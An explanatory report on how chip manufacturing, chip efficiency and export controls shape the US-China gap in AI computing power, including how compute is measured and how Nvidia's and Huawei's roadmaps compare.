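# How chip factories and chip efficiency are changing the US-China gap in AI computing power

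## What AI computing power is and where it is made

AI computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic that artificial intelligence models run on. It comes from AI chips, processors built for that arithmetic, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. American companies hold most of the world's supply, far more than Chinese companies do. The United States restricts China's purchases of AI chips and chipmaking machines to keep this gap large.

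Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated from customs records that the United States had acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. The estimate was published in October 2026 and reported by a Taiwanese news site (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share was about 10% of computing power but about 18% of chips, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

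Several forecasters expect the gap to widen. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire called the performance gap between American and Chinese chips "large and growing". Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in its 2026 policy paper *2028* that the compute gap "appears to be widening". Anthropic competes with Chinese AI labs and argues for tighter export controls, and the output figures it quotes match McGuire's high-production case, so the two papers amount to roughly one piece of evidence. In September 2026 Epoch AI forecast that the best chip from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, would go from about 7 times as fast on paper as the best one from Huawei, China's leading designer, to about 17.5 times as fast in 2027. But in the same model Huawei's total output, counting only chips built with Chinese-made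 memory, gains on Nvidia's between 2026 and 2028.

### What models use compute for

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. According to McGuire, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more computing power each time somebody uses it, so a company with too few chips can serve only a limited number of people, even if its model is good. Developers also use computing power for experiments, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* covers research as well as training and inference.

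Training and inference place different demands on a chip. Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, though it also needs data to move quickly. Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer.

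### Inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon or the finished package that a data centre buys. An AI chip in the second sense has two main components. The logic die does the arithmetic, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of short connections between them, far more than an ordinary circuit board could.

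A logic die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, roughly the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. To fit more computing power in a package, designers put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which made up most of the company's 2025 production, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This joining is called advanced packaging, and the version sold by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

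Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the use of logic, HBM and packaging in AI chips. A shortage of any one of these limits how many chips can be finished, however plentiful the others are. Huawei had this problem in 2025. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company could get far more logic dies than it had HBM to go with them.

### Nodes, yield and lithography

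Factories make dies by printing circuit patterns, layer after layer, on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. The usual measure of a factory's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process. To estimate computing power from wafer starts, a forecaster needs to know how many working dies each wafer produces and how much computing each die can do.

How much a die can do depends on its process node, the generation of technology used to make it. Names such as 7 nm and 3 nm once referred to a length on the chip but now label successive generations, each of which packs transistors more tightly. TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million. A TSMC die can therefore hold about twice as many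 arithmetic units as an SMIC die of the same size, and smaller transistors also generally use less energy per operation.

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to catch one. If $D$ is the number of defects per square millimetre and $A$ the area of the die, a simple model gives

$$\text{yield} = e^{-DA}.$$

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with a die of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Ignoring waste at the wafer's round edge, one wafer would give about 360 good phone dies or 11 good large ones. Each good large die has six times the area of a phone die but would use over thirty times as much wafer capacity. The 70% is an assumption, and the formula underestimates yields for AI chips, because designers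 include spare cores and switch off faulty ones. But larger dies do have lower yields, and Epoch AI thinks this explains why Huawei moved to smaller ones. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the 2026 Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in the example, that change would raise the yield of each die from about 18% to 35%.

Packaging has its own yield, and failures at this step are expensive because they can waste finished, working logic dies and HBM.

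Lithography is the printing step, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer with ultraviolet light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths as short as 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. EUV took decades to develop. The machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of tin, and the beam has to travel through a vacuum. Less than 1% of the energy from the source reaches the wafer, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and Dutch export rules keep them out of China.

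A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips through multi-patterning, which splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn. CSIS compares this to building a detailed image from overlaid stencils. SMIC used the method to reach 7 nm in 2022, further than outside experts had thought possible. Each extra exposure takes more machine time and adds a chance of error, so the same factory produces fewer wafers at higher cost. Epoch AI expects reliance on multi-patterning to limit SMIC to about 5 nm-equivalent density until at least the end of the decade.

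### One chip, several countries

Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips in the United States with software from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. It has no factory that could make the die, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which produces 90% of the world's advanced chips according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. TSMC prints the finest layers with ASML's machines. It buys tools for etching, depositing and inspecting those layers from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the HBM, which also goes to Taiwan because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there. That concentration allowed Epoch AI to estimate from customs records where the world's compute had gone.

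Nvidia's rivals use the same factories. Google designs its own AI chips, the TPUs, but its partner Broadcom handles their physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Trade statistics are a poor guide to where AI chips are made, because they record goods crossing borders and a chip may cross several before anyone can use it. For example, the United States runs a chip trade surplus with South Korea and has roughly balanced chip trade with Taiwan, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025).

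"US compute" is therefore shorthand, because American companies design the chips and buy most of them, but allied countries do much of the manufacturing. Forecasting US compute largely means forecasting the output of factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and assuming that they keep running and selling to American customers. The American advantage also depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which set their own rules on selling chipmaking machines to China.

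China is trying to rebuild the whole chain at home. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, describe this as a national priority on which the government has spent many billions of dollars. The main firms at each step are these:

| Step | US and allied side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon (US) | Huawei, Cambricon |
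| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys (US) | Huawei and others, developing replacements |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Imported DUV machines, no EUV |
| Other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US), Tokyo Electron, DISCO (Japan) | Naura, Hwatsing, and imports |

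The two columns have overlapped. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, they found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

None of these firms can expand quickly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that chip production became the binding limit on building AI data centres in 2026 because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Forecasters can therefore base much of a three-year projection on factories already under construction.

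### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Adding up chips of very different strength requires a common unit. The one that most estimates use is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. The H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the short, imprecise numbers that suit much AI work. Epoch AI divides another chip's peak 8-bit speed by that figure. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at about 1,000 trillion operations per second, comes to

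$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}979} \approx 0.51 \text{ H100e},$$

and 100,000 of them to about 51,000 H100e. In the same way, two data-centre campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. You and colleagues count 1.5 of those to one H100e, which makes the two sites worth nearly 870,000. Anyone repeating the sum should use the "dense" speed on a chip's data sheet. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip many of the calculations.

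American export rules use a different unit, total processing performance, or TPP. Epoch AI defines it as a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. For the H100, in trillions of operations per second, that is

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800.$$

On 16-bit numbers the H100 runs at half the speed, 989, and 989 × 16 gives the same answer. Multiplying by bit length removes the apparent advantage a chip gains from using less precise numbers. The Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 at either 8-bit (1,000 × 8) or 4-bit (2,000 × 4) precision, which is again about half the H100's score.

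TPP and 8-bit H100e agree for any chip that doubles its speed each time the bit length halves. They differ for chips with unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, which can raise TPP but not 8-bit H100e. Both measure theoretical peak performance and leave out memory and software. Epoch AI treats its conversions as approximate and most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2024

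In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, and restricted sales of chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, until new rules in October 2023 banned those too. It then designed the H20 to fit under the revised limits. The H100 and H200 exceed the TPP threshold almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. The controls also barred Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. In December 2024 the government added HBM to the controls, though Chinese companies had by then bought more than ten million stacks, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025 it announced that it would allow sales of the H200. In November 2026 it began to require licences for chips going to overseas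 data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* examines that rule in detail.

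## Deciding what to measure

A forecaster must first decide what to count and how to compare the US and Chinese totals. Even for the same set of chips, whether the gap is widening or narrowing can depend on these choices.

### Annual output or installed base

The installed base is all the compute in working order on a given date, so it measures how much developers can use now. Annual output is the compute that factories produce in one year. It measures how fast each side is building, which makes it better for judging the effect of a new factory or export rule.

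New and installed computing power can give quite different ratios. Suppose American companies have 20 units of computing power installed and Chinese companies have 2, and over the next year they add 10 and 2.5. The ratio of new computing power is 4 to 1, but the installed ratio only falls from 10 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1, because the old chips are still there.

When output grows quickly, the installed base follows it closely. If output doubles every year, the latest year's chips make up about half of all the compute ever produced, and chips more than three years old make up about an eighth. Forecasters have to assume some lifetime for a chip, but a wrong guess has little effect on their estimates when growth is fast.

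### Whose chips to count

The number of chips a country makes shows what it could do without foreign suppliers, but it is a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers have. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A count of domestic chips also needs a rule for what qualifies as made in China. By one estimate the paper cites, Taiwan's TSMC produced more than two million logic dies for the 910B and shipped them to shell companies acting for Huawei.

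Counting the compute a country's companies own includes the foreign chips they have bought, and shows how much compute a government could direct or restrict through its own firms. Counting the compute they can use also includes what they rent, and this count matters for how good a model Chinese developers can train. The chips' location doesn't answer either question. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers can use many of the systems it lists remotely, through cloud services.

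Mixing these counts causes errors. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia, the chips count as American by ownership and Chinese by use. A forecaster who takes the US total from ownership and the Chinese total from use counts them twice.

Many comparisons avoid national totals altogether and set Huawei against Nvidia. This is easier, because both companies publish specifications and roadmaps, and it answers a narrower question: could Huawei replace Nvidia as a supplier? It leaves out Google, Amazon and AMD on one side and Cambricon and others on the other. The omissions cancel out only if Nvidia's share of American output equals Huawei's share of Chinese output. Otherwise

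$$R_{\text{all}} = R_{\text{companies}} \times \frac{\text{Huawei's share of Chinese output}}{\text{Nvidia's share of American output}}.$$

If Nvidia outproduced Huawei by 12 to 1, and Nvidia made 60% of American compute and Huawei 50% of Chinese compute (both shares are invented), the American industry would outproduce the Chinese industry by 10 to 1. If Huawei's Chinese rivals then grew faster than Huawei, the ratio between the two companies could rise while the ratio between the two industries fell.

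### Arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth

Arithmetic speed suits forecasts about training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, suits forecasts about generating answers. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, does 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 3.0 times the 752 trillion of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The B200's memory bandwidth is 8,000 gigabytes per second, 2.5 times the 910C's 3,200. The 910C has almost as much bandwidth as Nvidia's older H100, which has 3,300 gigabytes per second, but is about a quarter slower at arithmetic.

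These are all data-sheet numbers. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, compared with the 76% expected from the data sheets. Such tests are scarce, and their results depend on the software and the task, so most forecasts use peak speeds.

### Number formats

FP16 and FP8 are floating-point number formats that use 16 and 8 bits. Chen Zhi of the Chinese chip start-up Moore Threads said that moving from FP16 to FP8 doubles computing efficiency and reduces the network bandwidth needed, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025).

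Halving the length of the number format doubles a chip's speed only if its designers built in support for the shorter format. Nvidia's B200 supports FP16, FP8 and FP4. The 910C has no FP8 mode, and when DeepSeek adopted a variant of FP8 in August 2025, it said it had designed the format for the next generation of Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports FP8 and FP4. The table below gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. It assumes that the B200 and the 950 double their speed with each halving of length, and that the 910C runs shorter formats at its FP16 speed.

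| | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 752 | 752 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B200 ÷ 910C | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| B200 ÷ 950 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Nvidia's B200 is 3, 6 or 12 times as fast as Huawei's 910C, depending on the number format. Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is slower than the 910C in FP16 but faster in FP8, so the B200's lead grows from 3.0 to 4.5 times in FP16 and shrinks from 6.0 to 4.5 times in FP8.

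The 910C can also do 8-bit integer arithmetic at about twice its FP16 speed, and counting that speed brings the ratio back to 3. Counting it is fair for inference, where developers often use integers, but less fair for training. FP16 is the safest choice for comparisons over many years, because older chips support it. But Pilz and colleagues note that training had already moved partly to 8-bit formats by 2025, so an FP16 comparison understates the advantage of chips that handle FP8 well.

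### Three meanings of "widening"

A forecaster with a total for each country can measure the gap as a difference, a ratio, or a time lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The gap can widen by one of these measures without widening by the others.

The difference in compute is the extra amount the leader has, for instance to serve more users. The ratio shows how many times larger the leader's training runs or research programme can be. The delay is how long the follower will take to reach the amount the leader has now. ChinaTalk's analysis of remote access, for example, gives its result in months of AI lead.

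The ratio has a simple rule. Let $R(0)$ be American compute divided by Chinese compute today, and let each side's compute multiply by a constant growth factor every year. After $t$ years,

$$R(t) = R(0) \times \left(\frac{\text{US growth factor}}{\text{Chinese growth factor}}\right)^t.$$

The ratio rises if the American growth factor is larger and falls if the Chinese one is larger. The starting ratio doesn't affect the direction, so two forecasters can disagree about the size of today's gap and still agree on whether it is widening or narrowing.

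In an invented example, the United States starts with ten times as much compute as China and doubles it every year, while China multiplies its own by 2.5.

| Year | US | China | Difference | Ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 40 months |
| 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 8 | 36 months |
| 2 | 40 | 6.3 | 33.8 | 6.4 | 32 months |
| 3 | 80 | 15.6 | 64.4 | 5.1 | 28 months |

In this table, the difference grows sevenfold in three years while the ratio halves, so "the gap is exploding" and "China is catching up" would both be accurate. The difference keeps growing as long as the United States adds more units each year than China does, which at these rates would continue for more than eight years.

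The delay column uses the formula

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln(\text{US growth factor})},$$

which assumes that American compute has grown at the same rate in the past. With steady American growth, the delay shrinks and grows with the ratio. They come apart when American growth changes. A ratio of 8 means a delay of three years if the United States doubles its compute every year, but six years if it doubles every two years. So if both countries slowed down equally, the ratio would stay the same while China fell further behind in time.

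Small errors in estimated growth rates compound. Suppose the US has 10 times as much AI computing power as China, and its total grows by a factor of 2.2 a year. After three years, the ratio would be 13.3 if China's total grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, but 7.7 if it grew by a factor of 2.4. Forecasters rarely know China's growth rate precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

The rule is also useful for checking published claims. Blablová and Rahman report that memory bandwidth grew about 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others between 2017 and 2025, and suggest that the two could reach parity as soon as the next generation. But at those rates, closing a gap that starts at a ratio of 2.5 would take about ten years. This estimate is rough because the rates describe chips in general while the ratio compares the two leaders, but the trend alone does not support parity within a generation.

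Total compute is the number of chips times the speed of each, so the gap per chip and the gap in total output can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's lead per chip will grow from 7 times to 17.5 times, a 2.5-fold increase. If both companies sold only their best chips, Huawei's chip count would have to grow by a factor more than 2.5 times Nvidia's for Huawei to gain on Nvidia in total output.

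### Why Chinese statistics look so different

In 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, estimated that China had 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" power and the United States 31%. Two years later Pilz and colleagues put the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and China's at 15%. The estimates differ mostly because the two groups counted different things at different times.

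CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), a white paper on China's computing power, uses data for 2022. CAICT multiplied the number of AI servers shipped in each of the previous six years by their average speed that year, converted the results to 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), and added them up. This gave China 178.5 exaflops out of a world total of 451. An exaflop (EFLOPS in Chinese statistics) is a billion billion operations per second.

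The count includes a lot of weak hardware. China's 178.5 exaflops came from about 820,000 servers, or roughly 220 trillion operations per second each. A single H100 does about 495 trillion in FP32, assuming speed halves when the number length doubles. The average server therefore had less than half the power of one H100, although AI servers commonly hold several chips. The estimate measures how much AI hardware of all kinds China had bought, and is a poor guide to how much it could gather for a large training run.

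It was also out of date within a year. The next edition, CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), applied the same method to 2023 data and put the United States at 43% and China at 33%. China's total had grown by a factor of 1.62 and the American total by about 2.7, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute rose from 0.78 to 1.30, as the growth rule predicts. In October 2025, *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) still quoted the older figures, 39% for China and 31% for the United States, without mentioning that they described 2022.

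Pilz and colleagues used a much narrower measure, counting only systems on a single campus that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when they began operating. They found these systems by searching company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources, and assigned each one to the country where it is located.

| Estimate | Data for | What it counts | US | China |
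|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2023 edition | 2022 | AI servers shipped over six years | 31% | 39% |
| CAICT, 2025 edition | 2023 | AI servers shipped over six years | 43% | 33% |
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Publicly known large AI systems, by location | 75% | 15% |

The dataset from Pilz and colleagues covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the 75% is a share of a sample. They think the sample is broadly representative, and some of the missing systems are American, since Google says little about where it puts its chips. Chinese owners may have become more secretive too. But if the dataset covers 15% of world capacity, China's overall share would return to 39% only if China had about 43% of the capacity outside the dataset, nearly three times its share inside it.

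### China's official total and its 2030 target

The Chinese government publishes its own national total, separate from CAICT's world shares. The industry ministry's five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (MIIT, 2026), lists 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in China at the end of 2025 and sets a target of 9,800 for 2030, but it gives no number format. According to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026), the National Data Administration reported the same 2025 total, specified FP16, and ranked China second in the world.

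The ministry's figure for the end of June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026). The state planning commission put the total above 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July, according to *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. Dividing by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 trillion operations per second gives about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, 2.2 million in June 2026 and 9.9 million for the 2030 target.

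These totals measure the capacity of computing facilities in China, regardless of who made the chips or how much of that capacity is used. People's Daily puts utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%, and ServerNews reports idle data centres in the government's programme to move computing to western China. The totals exclude compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

It is hard to tell how complete the count is, and its coverage may have changed. ServerNews reports that the June 2026 total was 177% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. The official series therefore doubled in the second half of 2025 and then grew 37% in the first half of 2026. Some of that jump could come from new chips and some from better reporting. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the ministry announced in September 2026 that it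 had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. Wider monitoring can raise the total even if no new chips are installed.

Other Chinese counts give different numbers. Gu reported that the market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725 EFLOPS for 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025, about a third below the official 2025 total. CAICT's 2025 edition gives two FP32 totals for 2023, both covering ordinary servers as well as AI ones. The ministry's total for computing infrastructure is 230 EFLOPS, and the total for all equipment shipped over six years is 435. The official 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 is 5.5 times CAICT's 289 for intelligent computing in 2023, but the change from FP32 to FP16 accounts for a factor of two.

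China's 2030 target is less ambitious than it looks, because going from 1,590 to 9,800 in five years takes growth of 44% a year, well below the recent pace. If American compute grew faster than that over those years, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise even if China hit its target exactly.

Official targets have also been poor forecasts. The government's October 2023 plan, in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for more than 300 EFLOPS of total compute by 2025, 35% of it for intelligent computing. That share is about 105 EFLOPS, or 210 in FP16 if the plan used FP32, as the ministry's totals did at the time. The reported figure for 2025 was more than seven times as high.

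## Projecting the performance of each chip

Nvidia and Huawei publish plans for their next chips several years ahead, so forecasters can start from those plans. Both plans came under pressure in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI had forecast that Nvidia's performance lead per chip would reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The lead was already that large by the autumn of 2026, and it will roughly halve early in 2027 if Huawei keeps to its new schedule.

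### The two roadmaps

The table lists dense peak speeds in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of operations per second. For comparison, the H100 reaches 1.98 PFLOPS in FP8. Huawei's speeds and dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, which covers the company's September 2026 conference. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia. Nvidia has not published final figures for Rubin Ultra, so that row uses Epoch AI's median estimates and assumes that the chip, like Rubin, runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed.

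| Launch | Chip | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4.5 | 9 | 8 | TSMC, 4 nm class |
| Early 2025 | Huawei Ascend 910C | none (0.75 in FP16) | none | 3.2 | 7 nm class |
| 2025 | Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | about 4.5 | 13.5 | 8 | TSMC, 4 nm class |
| Early 2026 | Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | SMIC N+3 |
| Late 2026 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 4 | SMIC N+3 |
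| Late 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 35 | 22 | TSMC N3P |
| Early 2027 | Huawei Ascend 960DT | 2 | 4 | 9.6 | SMIC N+3 |
| Q3 2027 | Huawei Ascend 960PR | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | SMIC N+3 |
| 2027 or 2028 | Nvidia Rubin Ultra | about 19 | about 38 | about 31 | TSMC, 3 nm class |
| 2028 | Huawei Ascend 970 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 | probably SMIC N+4 |
| 2028 | Nvidia Feynman | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | TSMC A16, stacked |
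| 2029 | Huawei Ascend 980 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 | SMIC, 5–7 nm class |
| 2030 | Huawei Ascend 990 | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished | SMIC, stacked |

Huawei sells its 950 and 960 generations in two versions. The PR version is for prefill and has slower memory. The DT version is for decode and training and has the fast memory that China finds hardest to obtain.

Nvidia also advertises 50 PFLOPS for Rubin in FP4 inference. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, identifies this as a sparse figure, so 35 PFLOPS is the fair number to compare with Huawei's.

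The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are slower than Rubin. Google's Ironwood, a TPU introduced in 2025, does about 4.6 PFLOPS in FP8 and has about 7.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which puts it close to a B200. Amazon's Trainium2 does about 1.3 PFLOPS, and its successor, Trainium3, introduced in December 2025, does about 2.5 PFLOPS. That is much closer to Huawei's 960 than to Rubin. Amazon makes up for this by buying very large numbers of its chips. Assuming that every American chip is as fast as Rubin would badly overstate total US computing power.

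### Why the improvements multiply

There are four physical ways to make a chip faster. Its designers can use denser transistors, make each die larger, put more dies in the package, or stack layers of logic on top of each other. All four increase the number of transistors, so to a first approximation

$$\text{speed} \propto \text{density} \times \text{die area} \times \text{dies per package} \times \text{layers} \times \text{work per transistor}.$$

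The last term covers the design of the arithmetic units, the clock speed and the power the chip can draw. Because the terms multiply, a company that is twice as good as a competitor at two of them has four times the performance per chip if the other terms are equal.

Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950, partly because it has more transistors. TSMC's N3P, the process used for Rubin, is 2.0 times as dense as SMIC's N+3, the process used for the 950 (224 million transistors per square millimetre against 113 million). If Rubin's two compute dies are each close to the maximum size of about 850 square millimetres, they have 2.1 times the area of the 950's two 400-square-millimetre dies. Rubin would then have about 4.2 times as many transistors, and the remaining factor of about 4.2 has to come from more work per transistor. Part of that comes from the layout, because Nvidia moved Rubin's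 input and output circuits onto separate small dies, which freed space on the main ones for arithmetic.

SMIC will not close the gap in transistor density soon. Epoch AI expects SMIC's N+4 process to increase density by only about 20%, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC plans to introduce its 1.6 nm-class A16 process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class process by 2029. On that schedule, TSMC's processes stay about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout.

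Huawei therefore has to find its gains elsewhere. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the planned improvement over the next two Ascend generations at 7 times, which matches the rise in FP4 speed from 2 PFLOPS on the 950 to 14 on the 970. It breaks down as

$$7 \approx 1.2 \times 3.0 \times 1.9.$$

The factor of 1.2 comes from denser transistors. The factor of 1.9 comes from number formats, because the 970 runs FP4 at nearly four times its FP8 speed and the 950 at only twice. That leaves a factor of 3.0 for more silicon and better design. If silicon had to supply all of it, the package would need about 2,400 square millimetres of logic, or six dies of the size used in the 950, which has two. Each extra die adds a part that can fail during packaging. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC's largest package can hold 5.5 times the area of a single lithography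 exposure in 2026, and TSMC plans to reach 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

Memory bandwidth is harder to raise this way. Data enters an ordinary logic die through its edges, and doubling the width of a die quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter. This limit has affected Nvidia's chips, whose FP8 speed rose by a factor of 3.9 from the B200 to Rubin while their memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.75. It also helps to explain why Huawei looks better in comparisons of bandwidth than of arithmetic.

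### Recomputing the gap

Epoch AI starts by comparing the B300, which does 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, with the Ascend 950, which does 2, a ratio of 6.75. Its projected ratio for 2027, about 17.5, matches two calculations that later events have made outdated: Rubin against the 950 (35 ÷ 2), and a Rubin Ultra twice as fast as Rubin against the 960DT (70 ÷ 4).

Rubin arrived on time. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Huawei's best chip was still the 950DT, so 17.5 became the current ratio a few months early. That ratio should not last long, because Huawei has moved the 960DT from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the same dates for both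 versions of the 960.

These are Nvidia's leads on the plans as they stood in December 2026:

| Period | Chips compared | FP4 | FP8 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Rubin | B300 and 950DT | 6.75 | about 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Late 2026 | Rubin and 950DT | 17.5 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Early 2027 | Rubin and 960DT | 8.75 | 8.75 | 2.3 |
| Late 2027 | Rubin and 960PR | 4.4 | 8.75 | 9.2 |
| Late 2028, before Feynman | Rubin Ultra and 970 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.2 |

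Nvidia's lead over Huawei jumps when Nvidia launches a chip and falls when Huawei does, so the figure for a given year depends a lot on the month chosen. In late 2026, the lead is near its largest in the series.

From late 2027 onwards, the FP4 column also makes Huawei's chips look better than they are for 8-bit work. Huawei's original 2025 roadmap, as reported by the trade site Converge Digest, listed the 970 at 4 PFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4. The new plan lists 3.6 and 14, which is 10% slower in FP8 and 75% faster in FP4. Huawei also doubled the 960PR's planned FP4 speed and left its FP8 speed unchanged. Tom's Hardware infers that Huawei substantially reworked the chip's low-precision arithmetic. The change helps developers whose models run well on 4-bit numbers, but not work that needs 8 bits. The 960PR is equivalent to two H100s by total processing performance, the measure in the export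 rules, but only one by FP8 speed. Epoch AI converts chips to H100e using FP8, so the faster FP4 adds nothing to Huawei's total output in Epoch's model, though an earlier launch could.

Nvidia made a similar trade. Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B200 in FP8 but only 1.8 times as fast in FP16, where it reaches 4 PFLOPS. If the 960 runs FP16 at half its FP8 speed, Rubin will be 4 times as fast as the 960 in FP16 in early 2027, a slightly smaller lead than the B200's 4.5 times over the 950.

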